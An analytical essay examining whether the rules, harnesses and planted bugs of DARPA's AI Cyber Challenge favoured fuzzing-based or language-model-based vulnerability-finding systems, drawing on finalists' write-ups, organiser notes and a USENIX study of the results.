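# Did the design of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge favour some kinds of system?

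## How the competition worked and what is in dispute

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a competition for programs that find and repair security flaws in other programs without human help. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran it from 2023 to 2025 with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. The contractor Kudu Dynamics organised the contest, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave the teams credits for their language models. Forty-two teams competed in the semifinal in August 2024. Seven reached the final, whose results came out at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2025. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won the first prize of $4 million, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

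Such a program is called a cyber reasoning system (CRS), and the finalists built theirs in quite different ways. Some relied mainly on fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs until one makes it crash. Others relied mainly on large language models to read the code and write the inputs. The organisers planted most of the vulnerabilities themselves and set the rules for what counted as finding one. Either the choice of vulnerabilities or the rules could have helped one kind of system more than the other.

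### What a system had to do

In the final, each CRS worked on real open-source projects in C or Java for a total of about 143 hours. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, count 48 scored challenges from 24 projects. The largest project was the network analyser Wireshark, with 4.9 million lines of code. Sixteen challenges were full-scan, covering a whole codebase. The other 32 were delta-scan, limited to flaws that a given code change introduced or exposed. A system could submit a proof of vulnerability (PoV), which is an input that reproducibly triggers a flaw, and a patch to remove the flaw. It could also judge bug reports that the organisers circulated, some of them false, and submit a bundle linking findings about the same vulnerability.

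The challenges came from OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Google (2024) reported that the service had found over 11,000 vulnerabilities in more than 1,200 projects, and described those projects as "shaped very similarly to AIxCC challenges".

In an invented example, a C library reads image files, and one of its functions handles captions. Each caption must start with the four letters CAPT, followed by one byte that gives the length of the text and then the text itself, which the function copies into a 16-byte buffer. The programmer forgot to check that the length is 16 or less, so a 200-character caption makes the function write 184 bytes past the end of the buffer, over whatever is stored there. This is a buffer overflow, and an attacker who supplies the file may be able to use it to take over the program.

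To test the function, developers write a harness, a small program that feeds a given input into one part of the software, here the caption reader. Overflows often cause damage without any visible sign, so the developers also build in a sanitizer, which stops the program when a certain kind of error occurs. AddressSanitizer, the usual choice for overflows, stops the program when it writes outside the buffer. In Java, where such memory errors are rare, the fuzzer Jazzer checks for other faults, such as system commands injected through the input.

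A fuzzer starts from sample files, changes bytes more or less at random, runs the harness on each result and keeps the inputs that reach new code. If a sample already holds a long enough caption, the job is easy: 239 of the 256 possible values of the length byte are too large. If no sample holds one, the fuzzer has to hit on the letters CAPT first, and the odds of doing so blindly are about one in 4.3 billion. (Real fuzzers have ways round this, such as dictionaries of likely words.)

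Symbolic execution gets past the same obstacle by treating the input bytes as unknowns. It collects the conditions along a path through the code (the first four bytes spell CAPT and the fifth exceeds 16) and uses a solver to find bytes that meet them. The concolic variant first follows a run on a concrete input, then solves for an input that would take a branch the run did not.

A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It might read the caption function, point out the missing check, write a short Python script that produces a file with CAPT and a length of 200, and run the harness on that file. Sheng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain*, describe almost exactly this as the simplest strategy of their team's system. The model receives a code change and the harness's source code and returns a script. If nothing crashes, the model receives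 the program's output and a summary of which code ran. By default, the system hands the task to another model after five failed rounds.

The 205-byte file is now a PoV, whichever method made it. A patch could add one line that rejects lengths above 16. The system rebuilds the library, confirms that the file no longer crashes it and runs the project's own tests. Sheng and colleagues explain that a valid patch also had to withstand every other team's PoVs, so a fix that rejected only the length 200 would fail against a rival's file with a length of 90. At least one planted flaw closely resembled this one. The organisers' notes in AIxCC's *Littoral Bonsai* describe an out-of-bounds write in the device-rule parser of systemd, the Linux service manager. The flaw's author thought it tricky to patch and "inspired by how buggy string parsing in C is".

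### The seven finalists

Most public information comparing the seven systems comes from a study by Zhang and colleagues, published at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. Its 21 authors had a stake in the event. Ten belong to Team Atlanta, three to the finalist Fuzzing Brain and two to the finalist Lacrosse, and six work for Kudu Dynamics. Taesoo Kim of Team Atlanta initiated and directed the study, and ARPA-H and a gift from Team Atlanta funded it. The researchers read the code of all seven submissions, used the organisers' database of scores and logs, and questioned every team. They then sent their classification of techniques to all seven teams, and three confirmed it.

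The study's scores and submission counts come from the organisers' records and leave little room for bias. Its explanations of why a team did well or badly are more open to bias, and the fuzzer it uses to gauge how hard the bugs were is part of Team Atlanta's system.

On this evidence, 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse were among the teams that relied most on fuzzing. 42-b3yond-6ug, based at Northwestern University, built its BugBuster system around conventional fuzzing and program analysis, and used language models only for secondary tasks such as writing starting inputs. Lacrosse's system coordinated its fuzzers with a task distributor written in Lisp, and those fuzzers found all of its inputs that triggered bugs. Its language models also identified suspected bugs, but the system used these only for no-proof patches, which are submitted without a triggering input.

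Team Atlanta and Shellphish each combined a wide range of techniques. Team Atlanta's system, described in *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), ran several fuzzing engines side by side on C code and another that steered towards chosen places in the program. It also used concolic execution, which no other finalist used, and language-model agents that wrote inputs. Shellphish, a university team, assembled 53 components. In one of them, models wrote grammars, which are formal descriptions of a valid input format, and a fuzzer built its inputs from these.

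The security company Trail of Bits broke the work into fixed sequences of steps and used a language model only where older tools fell short. According to Trail of Bits (2025), its Buttercup system supplements the standard fuzzers for C and Java with test cases written by language models.

Theori and Fuzzing Brain are at the other end, relying mainly on language models. Theori (2025) calls its approach "LLM-first", with fuzzing and static analysis (examining code without running it) as backup. Models read the code, a single function or several files at a time, and report suspected bugs. A query costing about a tenth of a cent scores each report. An agent then examines at most the top fifth, at about 50 cents each, and another agent tries to write an input that triggers each remaining bug. Fuzzing Brain, from Texas A&M University, ran ten model-based strategies for PoVs and 13 for patches alongside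 one plain fuzzer. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, written from interviews before the results were out, says that about 90% of Fuzzing Brain's PoVs came from direct model reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues found agents that have models write triggering inputs directly in five of the seven systems, all except 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse. Theori's statement that no other team had chosen this approach is therefore incorrect.

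All seven finalists ran fuzzers in parallel and all seven used language models, so it is too coarse to divide them into fuzzing hybrids, which find bugs mainly by fuzzing, and LLM-first systems, whose agents identify suspected bugs and write the inputs. In five systems, the models' inputs, including failed ones, went to the fuzzers. In three, information from the fuzzers also went back to the models. If a model writes an input that almost triggers a bug, and a fuzzer then changes two bytes and crashes the program, neither method found the bug alone. Theori saw its fuzzer do this, sometimes before the agent that supplied the input had crashed the target itself. The same problem arises with Team Atlanta's logs, which are also incomplete. Kim and colleagues trace 84 of 118 verified PoVs to a single module, but that module combines fuzzing, concolic execution and model-written inputs.

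The labels also depend on who assigns them. Trail of Bits, which had not seen its rivals' code, grouped 42-b3yond-6ug with Team Atlanta as balancing AI and traditional methods. Zhang and colleagues, who had read the code, described 42-b3yond-6ug's bug finding as centred on fuzzing and program analysis.

### Standings and headline counts

The scores below come from Zhang and colleagues, and the numbers of vulnerabilities found from Kim and colleagues. The third column is a rough placing, for the reasons just given.

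| Place | Team (system) | Main approach to finding bugs | Final score | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Team Atlanta (Atlantis) | Broad mixture | 392.8 | 43 |
| 2 | Trail of Bits (Buttercup) | Fixed workflows, fuzzers with model-written inputs | 219.4 | 28 |
| 3 | Theori (RoboDuck) | LLM-first | 210.7 | 34 |
| 4 | Fuzzing Brain (FuzzingBrain) | LLM-first | 153.7 | 28 |
| 5 | Shellphish (Artiphishell) | Broad mixture | 135.9 | 28 |
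| 6 | 42-b3yond-6ug (BugBuster) | Fuzzing | 105.0 | 41 |
| 7 | Lacrosse (Lacrosse) | Fuzzing | 9.6 | 1 |

The two fuzzing-centred systems took the last two places by score, but one of them found the second-most vulnerabilities, two fewer than the winner. Kim and colleagues give each team's finds as a share of 70 planted vulnerabilities. This is probably not quite right, because the figures match the numbers of accepted PoVs in the later study, and PoVs for real, unplanted bugs also counted. Trail of Bits reports submitting a PoV for one such bug.

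DARPA reports that the teams together found 54 different planted vulnerabilities and patched 43. It first put the total planted at 70, which gave the rates of 77% found and 61% patched reported in CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*. DARPA later corrected the total to 63, which Zhang and colleagues also use, and the rates rose to 86% and 68%. It cited a further review by the competition's administrator, but neither DARPA nor Zhang and colleagues explain which seven were removed, or why. DARPA's corrected text also describes the 68% as a share of the vulnerabilities identified, but it is a share of all 63; 43 of the 54 identified would be 80%. In the semifinal, which had different rules, the rates were 37% and 25%.

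The counts of real bugs differ as well. DARPA announced 18 in August 2025, six in C and twelve in Java. Eleven had patches, all for Java code according to CyberScoop. Zhang and colleagues count 25 in ten projects, 12 of them patched. Woeste counts 27 in *Hack to the Future*, an account on the Open Source Security Foundation's website, and the security firm Ada Logics reproduced all of them. No source reconciles the three figures. Timing may explain part of the gap, since checking continued after the announcement. The count also depends on what a project accepts as a vulnerability. Maintainers did not consider some of Woeste's 27 to be security problems. Apache POI, a Java library for office documents, for example, tells its users to expect any type of exception when they process a file.

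### Three readings of the result

On one reading, the format favoured fuzzing. Scored challenges came with harnesses and sanitizers, and a system earned points for discovery only if it triggered a failure through a harness, which fuzzers are built to do.

The opposite argument is that the bugs favoured language models. People wrote most of them by hand for the competition, and many were in short code changes that the systems received. A language model could find such a flaw by reading the change, while a fuzzer would have to find it by trial and error.

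A third view is that the ranking is weak evidence of how well either method works. The differences in the teams' scores may have come less from how they looked for bugs than from patches, penalties for wrong submissions, spending and whether their systems kept running for the whole round.

These are readings to test, and no finalist has declared any of them as its view. Zhang and colleagues come closest to the third when they write that stability "accounts for most of the score gap", but they were explaining the scores, not judging fuzzing against language models. Contrary to the first reading, Team Atlanta had expected the organisers to steer the contest away from fuzzing to encourage the use of language models. It also thought fuzzing had a clear advantage in the harder part of the job, producing an input that reaches the bug.

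## The case that the format favoured fuzzing

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines a vulnerability as a flaw that "enables a harness-reachable crash". Only a PoV that went through one of the supplied harnesses earned points for discovery. The harnesses all followed the pattern of libFuzzer, the default fuzzing engine in OSS-Fuzz, and the organisers also used libFuzzer to check the PoVs.

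A fuzzer produces this evidence in its normal operation, while a system that reads code needs extra steps to produce it. A model might notice that a server accepts expired passwords, but this flaw causes no crash, so the model cannot write a PoV for it. Nor can it write one for a real overflow in a function that no harness calls. Patching either flaw would have earned no points, since the organisers gave points only for patches that stopped a known crash. Among the bug reports the organisers circulated, the true ones all described crashes that a harness could reach.

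How much of a project was in scope therefore depended on its harnesses. Zhang and colleagues count 55 for nDPI, a library that identifies network traffic, and one for the video decoder dav1d. Even when a harness reached a flaw, a system that had found it by reading code still had to construct the input bytes to trigger it. Theori built a separate tool for this, in which a model writes a Python function that takes meaningful values, such as a user name and password, and packs them into the format the harness expects. An agent can then check in a debugger that each value arrives in the right variable. The finished function can be reused for every later bug behind the same harness, so most of this work was needed only once per harness.

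Five further challenges in the final, including versions of the OpenSSL cryptography library and the FreeRTOS operating system, had no harnesses. DARPA classed them as "unscored research", gave them no budget of their own and offered only the possibility of some recognition. Deciding which part of a program to test, and writing the code that calls it, takes an understanding of the program that a fuzzer lacks and a language model may have. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists SHERPA, an automatic harness generator, among the software released with the results, so the organisers evidently thought machines could do this work.

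It made sense to rely on crashes because a computer can check them. DARPA wrote in its draft rules, *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Request for Comments (RFC)* (2023), that "scoring must also be automated". A report that a function looks unsafe needs a human judge, and most such reports are wrong. Theori put the false-positive rate of the conventional static analyser in its own system at around 99.9%. Although its system had the most to gain from a looser rule, Theori defended the requirement for an input that triggers the bug. In *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round*, the company explains that it audits code for a living and that this requirement saves its analysts from wasting time on false alarms.

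This is a good reason to ask for an input, but a weaker reason to accept only inputs that go through a supplied harness, which is the restriction that excluded so much of the code.

DARPA also promised in the draft rules that the scoring "will not incentivize any particular approach or methodology". Four months later, in its *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024), it promised only to weigh all submissions uniformly if they conformed to the rules. The later promise is weaker, because a rule can apply equally to everyone and still suit one method better.

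### From many languages to two

The first plan was much broader. Trail of Bits' *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format*, written in early 2024, lists Java, Rust, Go, JavaScript, TypeScript, Python, Ruby and PHP as possible languages, alongside C and C++, which would make up at least half of the challenges. DARPA mentioned cross-site scripting as a weakness that might turn up more often in a language like PHP. In this kind of attack, a web page runs an attacker's code in a visitor's browser, usually without causing a crash.

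By the semifinal only C and Java remained, with the Linux kernel among the C targets. The organisers dropped the kernel for the final. In *Two-year Recap*, lkmidas, a member of the team 42-b3yond-6ug, writes that they narrowed the scope after much consideration and several rounds of feedback. The move to OSS-Fuzz also had a practical motive. Zhang and colleagues report that preparing each semifinal project individually had taken a great deal of engineering.

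The narrowing probably removed bugs that suit systems that read code, but its effect is easy to overstate. C was always going to supply at least half of the challenges, and it supplied 40 of the 63 planted bugs in the final. Java, the other language kept, proved harder for fuzzers. Dropping the kernel, if anything, hurt a fuzzing team. lkmidas recalls that 42-b3yond-6ug had a group working on kernel fuzzing and was the only semifinalist to find a bug in the kernel challenge.

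OSS-Fuzz helped both fuzzing-first and LLM-first systems. Its projects come with working harnesses, and five of the seven finalists had collected old test files from public sources to give their fuzzers better starting inputs. But an LLM-first system also has to compile the software with debugging information, with each sanitizer and again with every attempted patch. Theori says this is difficult in general and was "only made possible by the packaging already done by oss-fuzz".

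### What counted as proof in each round

The semifinal had rules that are often wrongly attributed to the final. In the semifinal, a PoV had to come with what DARPA called a proof of understanding. The system had to correctly name the sanitizer that its input would set off. It also had to identify the commit (the recorded code change) that had introduced the bug. To make this workable, the organisers planted at most one flaw in each commit.

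The final dropped both demands. Any reproducible crash in the software itself counted, whether or not a sanitizer had caused it, and lkmidas notes that this included timeouts and running out of memory. Submissions still had a field for a sanitizer, but it specified only which build of the program the organisers should run, not the kind of bug.

This change probably helped fuzzers only slightly. They find crashes without identifying the cause, but the old test did not require a system to understand the cause either. The crash report that a fuzzer saves already names the sanitizer, and a script can find the commit that introduced the bug by running the same input against successive versions until the crash appears.

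Trail of Bits objected to it for a different reason. The standard catalogue of software weaknesses has separate entries for out-of-bounds writes, out-of-bounds reads and improper operations on a buffer, and all three can describe a single bug. If the organisers supplied a sanitizer for each and accepted only one answer, they would reject valid proofs, and a rejected proof lowered a team's score. The company asked for coarser categories. Such rejections would have been unfair to every kind of system, so the objection does little to support the claim that the rules favoured fuzzing. The final removed the problem by no longer requiring a match.

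The treatment of patches matters more. In the semifinal, a team could submit a patch only for a bug it had already proved, so a system that could identify and repair a flaw but not trigger it got nothing for the repair. This favoured systems that were good at finding crashes over systems that were good at reading code. DARPA seems never to have explained the rule, but the scoring process suggests a reason. When a PoV scored, the server issued an identifier for that bug, and each patch had to include one so that the organisers knew which tests to run against it.

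Zhang and colleagues, a group that includes six of the organisers' contractors, list the tie between patches and PoVs among the semifinal's design flaws, because it penalised systems that were good at patching but weak at discovery. The final dropped the tie and tested each patch against PoVs from all the teams and the organisers, so a team could earn points for repairing a bug it had never triggered. But a bug still counted only if a team or the organisers had an input that crashed the program.

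### What a fuzzer could find alone

Zhang and colleagues afterwards ran the best test of how well the planted bugs suited fuzzing, using a fuzzer from Team Atlanta's system. They gave it 16 processor cores for each harness known to lead to a planted bug, let the parallel instances share inputs, and used the OSS-Fuzz settings from the final. Each run lasted up to six hours, as long as a delta-scan challenge and half as long as a full-scan one. They made three runs and counted a bug as found if any of them hit it.

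The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 bugs, or 54%. In C it found 30 of 40, and in Java only four of 23.

The fuzzer's total of 34 equals Theori's in the final and exceeds those of four other teams, even though the teams' totals include some unplanted bugs. But the comparison favours the fuzzer, because it was directed to the right places, while a competing system had only one attempt and had to spread its machines over many harnesses and several challenges at once. The test therefore shows how hard the bugs were for a fuzzer directed in this way, but not what a fuzzer would have scored in the final.

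Zhang and colleagues give several reasons for the gap between the languages. Java inputs often must follow a strict format such as XML. Many of the planted Java bugs were timeouts or memory exhaustion, which fuzzers handle badly. OSS-Fuzz also supplies poorer sample files for Java.

The organisers' choice of bugs partly explains the high figure for C. According to their notes, they meant the bugs in Wireshark, the proxy program shadowsocks and systemd to be mostly easy to fuzz, because those challenges were there to test patching and the ability to tell bugs apart. These three projects account for 21 of the 40 C bugs. Even if the fuzzer found all 21, it also found nine of the other 19. An easy PoV still earned up to two points, the same as a hard one.

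However, the finalists found 22 bugs that the fuzzer had missed, eight in C and 14 in Java. Zhang and colleagues mainly credit the language models, which could work out what input a given piece of code required. Their best evidence is Fuzzing Brain, which added only language models to its plain fuzzer and still found several of these bugs. DARPA counted 54 planted bugs found by the seven systems together. This implies that 32 of them, more than half, were among the 34 that the fuzzer could find.

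### PoV points by language

Any advantage the format gave fuzzing should be clearer in the points for PoVs than in the final ranking, which depended heavily on patches. The table lists the PoV points that Zhang and colleagues report, with Java's share of each team's total.

| Team | PoV points in C | PoV points in Java | Java's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 52.6 | 27.0 | 34% |
| Trail of Bits | 31.0 | 21.3 | 41% |
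| Theori | 22.7 | 31.6 | 58% |
| Fuzzing Brain | 22.6 | 29.7 | 57% |
| Shellphish | 31.4 | 16.5 | 34% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 49.1 | 21.1 | 30% |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0% |

The scores roughly match what one would expect from the fuzzer test. In C, the fuzzing-centred 42-b3yond-6ug came close to Team Atlanta and scored more than twice as much as either LLM-first team. In Java, the two LLM-first teams came first and second, and they were the only teams that scored more in Java than in C.

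The C scores are harder to compare, however. All but one of the planted Java bugs came in the first two of the final's seven phases, when most systems were still running. About 15 of the C bugs came later, when some systems had stopped. Theori's system stopped after the fourth phase, and it may also have had trouble with the Wireshark challenges. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider the Java scores more meaningful. Outages probably do not explain the whole difference in C, though, because Fuzzing Brain scored almost the same as Theori there, and the study does not name it among the systems that shut down.

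A PoV was worth at most two points, so 42-b3yond-6ug's 21.1 points in the Java column mean it found at least 11 Java bugs. The fuzzer in the laboratory had found four. Better starting files may explain some of the difference, since the team gave its fuzzers inputs that had triggered past vulnerabilities as well as ones written by a language model. Unplanted bugs probably explain some of it too. Zhang and colleagues list 15 of these in Java, mostly stack overflows (typically from a function that calls itself too many times) or memory exhaustion. Such failures count as crashes under the final's definition, and detecting them doesn't require a sanitizer.

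### When counting crashes went wrong

A crash clearly shows that something has failed, but it does not reliably show how many things have failed. Two challenges illustrated this in opposite ways.

One was PDFBox, a Java library for reading PDF files. The organisers had planted six bugs behind a single harness for extracting text. Four made the program hang and two exhausted its memory. When a program hangs, the crash report shows only where it happened to be when time ran out, so different bugs are hard to tell apart. One of the hangs was also easy to trigger, and once a fuzzer had found it, run after run ended there and never reached the two memory bugs behind it. A system could get round this by patching the easy bug during the search and carrying on, but no finalist tried it. The systems never triggered four of the library's planted bugs, so nobody patched them. The crash-based format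 did not help fuzzers here, because it admitted a type of crash that they handle badly.

The five bugs planted in shadowsocks were all the same mistake, reading past the end of a buffer, on different lines of one large function that parses configuration text. The organisers counted them as five vulnerabilities, but several systems grouped their crashes by function or similarity, treated them as one bug, and lost the points for the rest. Submitting more of them would have been the better choice, because a duplicate PoV carried no accuracy penalty. lkmidas writes that in 42-b3yond-6ug's practice rounds, both the organisers' method of comparing crash reports and a language model had merged bugs with different causes, so the team kept a cruder rule that merged less.

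A maintainer would probably not have opened five tickets for the same mistake repeated in shadowsocks. Three systems patched shadowsocks bugs for which they had no PoV, since a model that recognised the pattern could fix every instance together. Under the scoring formula, such a patch earned points for one patch, while five separate PoVs earned points for five. For discovery at least, the scoring favoured a system that produced many distinct crashes over one that identified them as the same mistake.

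Teams also lost points over smaller details of the crash test. One systemd bug crashed the program only on the second execution of the same input. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but systems that tried it only once discarded a valid proof. AddressSanitizer could not detect an integer overflow in dav1d, which needed a different sanitizer, and only Trail of Bits handled it correctly. Neither case favours one method of search, because inputs written by a model and inputs found by a fuzzer had to pass the same check.

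### What the LLM-first teams made of it

Theori and Fuzzing Brain had the most reason to complain about the format, but neither seems to have done so. Theori chose its approach because it was the most interesting one to build and because the system would improve as the models did. The company blamed its main failures on supporting software rather than on the basic idea. Theori's *Building Effective LLM Agents* acknowledges that a "fuzzing-first" design makes limited use of language models but can still be the basis of a competitive entry. The abstract of Sheng and colleagues' paper on Fuzzing Brain's system does not criticise the format. It reports that the team found flaws, six of them previously unknown, and produced 14 patches.

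Competitors' silence is weak evidence, particularly from a team that had just won $1.5 million for third place. But rivals also thought that language models could cope with the harness requirement. Trail of Bits said Theori's agents had an advantage over fuzzing on inputs with a complicated structure, such as well-formed web addresses and binary protocols. The most telling remark came from lkmidas, on the fuzzing side, who wrote some 12 hours before the results that 42-b3yond-6ug had not believed an LLM-first system could be effective in this competition and had been "proven very wrong". lkmidas also suspected that DARPA had really wanted such a system.

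## The case that the injected bugs favoured language models

In January 2024, before the contest began, Trail of Bits commented on DARPA's draft rules. The sample challenge in those rules was a Linux kernel flaw, published in 2021, that the organisers had put back into the kernel's code. The company expected the other challenges to follow this pattern and thought they would give systems built on language models an unfair advantage. The training data of commercial models almost certainly included such flaws, and in some cases blog posts explaining them in detail, so a model could recall an answer that other systems had to work out. Trail of Bits also predicted that systems which did well for this reason would struggle outside the competition. It asked DARPA to avoid any flaw published before the models' training data ended.

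Trail of Bits also expected teams to know all the projects in advance, and worried that they could study the code and tailor their systems to it. This would help fuzzers and static analysers as well as language models, but the resulting systems might be of little use on other software. The company therefore asked DARPA to base at least 65% of the challenges on projects kept secret until each stage began.

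### What DARPA changed

For the semifinal, DARPA promised that fewer than a third of the planted bugs would derive from existing ones. The organisers also replaced each project's history with one large initial commit, followed by a series of their own commits, some harmless and some containing a bug. Only these later commits counted. They then dropped an earlier ban on comparing versions of the code, since they thought such comparisons would now reveal less. But they named the Linux kernel and the automation server Jenkins months ahead and urged teams to practise on them. According to lkmidas, the semifinal used five projects, so at most three can have been secret.

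DARPA promised not to disclose any projects before the final began. Zhang and colleagues report that the organisers wrote most of the bugs by hand, inspired by past flaws, to keep them out of the models' training data. New rules barred teams from training a model to act as a lookup table from projects to vulnerabilities. The rules also barred systems from comparing the challenge code with the public version or trying to recognise the organisers' programming style. DARPA warned that doing either would probably lead to disqualification.

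These changes dealt with most of the memorisation problem, with at least one likely exception. One challenge used the Java logging library Log4j as it stood in July 2013, and Zhang and colleagues classify its bug as expression-language injection. Both details match Log4Shell, a flaw that entered the library that month and became notorious when it was discovered in 2021. Zhang and colleagues do not make this connection, but any commercial model of 2025 would have been trained on a great deal of text about Log4Shell.

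The secrecy was also incomplete, because the data-transfer program curl had already appeared in the unscored practice rounds. DARPA's *Dictionaries and leap seconds* gives this as the organisers' reason for not setting a full scan of curl in the final. They therefore planted all of curl's bugs in code changes, where they were easier to locate.

### Clues in a planted bug

A language model trained on public source code may be able to spot the organisers' changes even if the rules forbid teams to build a detector for them. For example, a model that has learned curl's code well may flag a feature that curl never had, without comparing the altered code with the original. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happened.

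Some of the planted code was conspicuous. Among the practice-round challenges, lkmidas found a few bugs that fired only if the input contained a string such as "crashycrashy" or "eMezilaireseD", which is "DeserializeMe" backwards. Zhang and colleagues describe three bugs from the final, in curl, systemd and the Java library Commons Compress, as backdoors labelled with a "flag" string, in the style of hacking contests. A system only had to delete the backdoor to repair the bug.

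Anyone reading the code, human or model, would probably notice such a string. But it can also help a fuzzer that has a dictionary of words taken from the source code, and four of the finalists built dictionaries of some kind. lkmidas thought the practice-round strings would favour fuzzing with grammars, which was Shellphish's speciality.

A better argument is that the code changes were small enough for a model to read at once. The delta-scans with planted bugs changed between 163 and 1,407 lines, with a median of 455 in Zhang and colleagues' list, whereas curl as a whole has about 240,000 lines. Fuzzers could also use the location of the changes, and 42-b3yond-6ug had one that steered towards the changed functions. But a fuzzer still has to find an input that reaches the flaw, while a model can often infer from the changed lines what that input has to contain.

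The results fit this account. Of the 22 planted bugs that the finalists found and the laboratory fuzzer missed, 15 were in delta-scans, although delta-scans held only 30 of the 63 planted bugs. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence of a real skill, and it probably is, but some of the finalists' advantage may come from having the code change to work from. The fuzzer was pointed at the right harness, but nothing steered it towards the changed lines.

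The size of a change also indicated whether it contained a planted bug. Every delta-scan of under 1,500 lines had at least one, while the five delta-scans without any ranged from about 3,200 lines to more than a million. The teams could not be sure of this beforehand, but a system that assumed every short change contained a bug would have been right each time. The final never tested systems on short changes with nothing wrong in them, which are more common.

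### The bugs in curl

In *AIxCC curl details* (October 2025), Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, reviewed what the organisers had added to his project. Three of the six planted bugs were in protocols that the organisers had invented, one of them called "totallyfineprotocl" [sic]. Each of the three crashed the program by making it use a null pointer, an address that points to nothing. Stenberg called the first "rather crude" and thought the other two very similar.

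The fourth bug involved X-Powered-By, a header in which a web server can name the software it runs on. The added code copied the header's text into a 64-byte buffer without checking the text's length. DARPA's *Very Normal, Everything Is Fine V4 + XHTTPwned* describes this as a "trivial buffer overflow". The fifth was in a new login method for DICT, a protocol for looking up words, where a debug message could pass formatting codes to a function that acts on them. The last was in code that spelled out the current second in words. Its list of words had no entry for a leap second, so a value above 59 sent the code past the end of the list.

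Stenberg called all of these bugs "rather straight forward" and not deeply hidden. He suspected that many tools could already find them, and wrote that future competitions needed to "up their game". He added that he had not looked much at the other projects, where the bugs might have been harder.

He was judging how easily a reader would spot the bugs, but systems had to trigger them to earn points for discovery. The laboratory fuzzer missed the "trivial" X-Powered-By overflow. It also missed the first null-pointer bug, which the organisers rated as medium difficulty in DARPA's *Very Normal, Everything Is Fine V2*. Zhang and colleagues point out that the program reached both pieces of code through function pointers, which hide the route from one function to the next. For the null-pointer bug, the harness also required input in which every item carries its own type and length, a structure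 that random changes easily break. The finalists' systems found both bugs. These are probably the clearest cases in the final of bugs that suited a language model, because they were obvious in the code but hard to trigger by trial and error.

No system found the other two null-pointer bugs, and neither did the fuzzer. The organisers had designed the series to get steadily harder, and they rated one bug "hard" in DARPA's *Very Normal, Everything Is Fine V3* and the other "maniac difficulty". To reach them, a system had to produce input that would have the correct value after bit-level arithmetic in one case and AES encryption with Base64 encoding in the other. Zhang and colleagues blamed the failures on hallucination, saying that the models kept getting the calculations wrong and needed tools to check them.

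This limits how much the location hints can have helped. All three null-pointer bugs looked alike to Stenberg because the faulty lines were alike, and a model could presumably recognise them just as easily. But in two of the three cases, recognising the fault did not lead any system to a working input.

Stenberg also wondered whether a fifth curl challenge, listed as having zero vulnerabilities, was a trick question. The organisers left several challenges, including this one, without planted bugs so that the systems could look for real ones. The code change in the curl challenge covered 51,469 lines, and no team found anything in it.

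### Why the organisers planted bugs

Someone told Stenberg that the general idea had been to put back flaws from curl's own past, since these were at least genuine. He did not know why the organisers had not done so. Trail of Bits' objection probably explains it, since curl's old flaws are public and the models might have remembered them. The organisers mostly chose new bugs, which avoided that problem but might look artificial.

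Planting bugs also made scoring practical, because the organisers had an input that triggered each one and knew how many there were. With real flaws alone, nobody could have known what share the systems had missed.

Zhang and colleagues say that the organisers modelled the delta-scans on the work of maintainers, who routinely review proposed changes. That is a good reason to show a system the change, but it does not justify planting a bug in 27 of the 32 changes, since most changes to a real project contain no vulnerability.

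### Real vulnerabilities

If the planted bugs made language models look better than they are, the models should do worse at finding flaws that nobody planted. The challenges without planted bugs seem a natural test of this. Zhang and colleagues count eight such challenges, but their own list shows twelve, seven full-scans and five delta-scans. The teams found two real flaws in these twelve: a stack overflow in a health-data library and a case of memory exhaustion in the monitoring tool HertzBeat. Two is a small number, but nobody knows how many flaws there were to find.

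The other 23 real flaws in the study's list were in challenges that also had planted bugs. Thirteen were in PDFBox and Apache POI, again mostly stack overflows or memory exhaustion. The ten in C were four integer overflows, two buffer overflows, two program aborts, a memory leak and an invalid memory access. A fuzzer can trigger faults like these without understanding the code, so they are weak evidence that reading code works on real software.

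Woeste's organisation, the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), managed the disclosures, and she gives two further reasons to think ordinary fuzzing could find some of these bugs. OSS-Fuzz had already found one of the 27 issues in her count, but the affected project had not yet fixed it. Some other projects fixed their bugs before anyone reported them. Woeste thinks this is probably because the teams had sent those projects new harnesses, and fuzzing with them found the same bugs.

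The systems patched about half of the real flaws in the study's list, but 80% of the planted bugs that they found. This gap would be expected if planted bugs were easier to repair, and some, like the "flag" backdoors, clearly were. But the two groups also contained different kinds of bug, so planting may not explain the whole gap.

The semifinal adds little evidence. DARPA (2025) reports that the systems found one real bug, in the database engine SQLite3, and 22 planted ones. But only the organisers' own commits were in scope, so the systems had little reason to look for older flaws.

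The systems' findings were of mixed use to maintainers. Woeste, whose account DARPA funded, writes that the systems found many valid issues, but that some had lost their value by the time the reports arrived. She suggests that future systems read a project's documentation first, to avoid reporting bugs that the project does not treat as security problems. Zhang and colleagues count three real flaws found in curl, but two months after the final Stenberg was still waiting for details of some of the teams' scans of it. He suspected that the teams had struggled mainly with the number of other issues, right and wrong, that such tools report. One commercial tool, ZeroPath, had recently given him more than 600 potential issues in curl.

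The LLM-first team FuzzingBrain argues in *Our Key Achievements* that finding real bugs, "not just competition artifacts", showed that its approach worked outside the contest. Its results since the competition support this more strongly than the final did. By Woeste's count in May 2026, the team's system had found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, including the printing system CUPS and the reverse-engineering tool Ghidra. Maintainers had confirmed 43 of them and patched 36.

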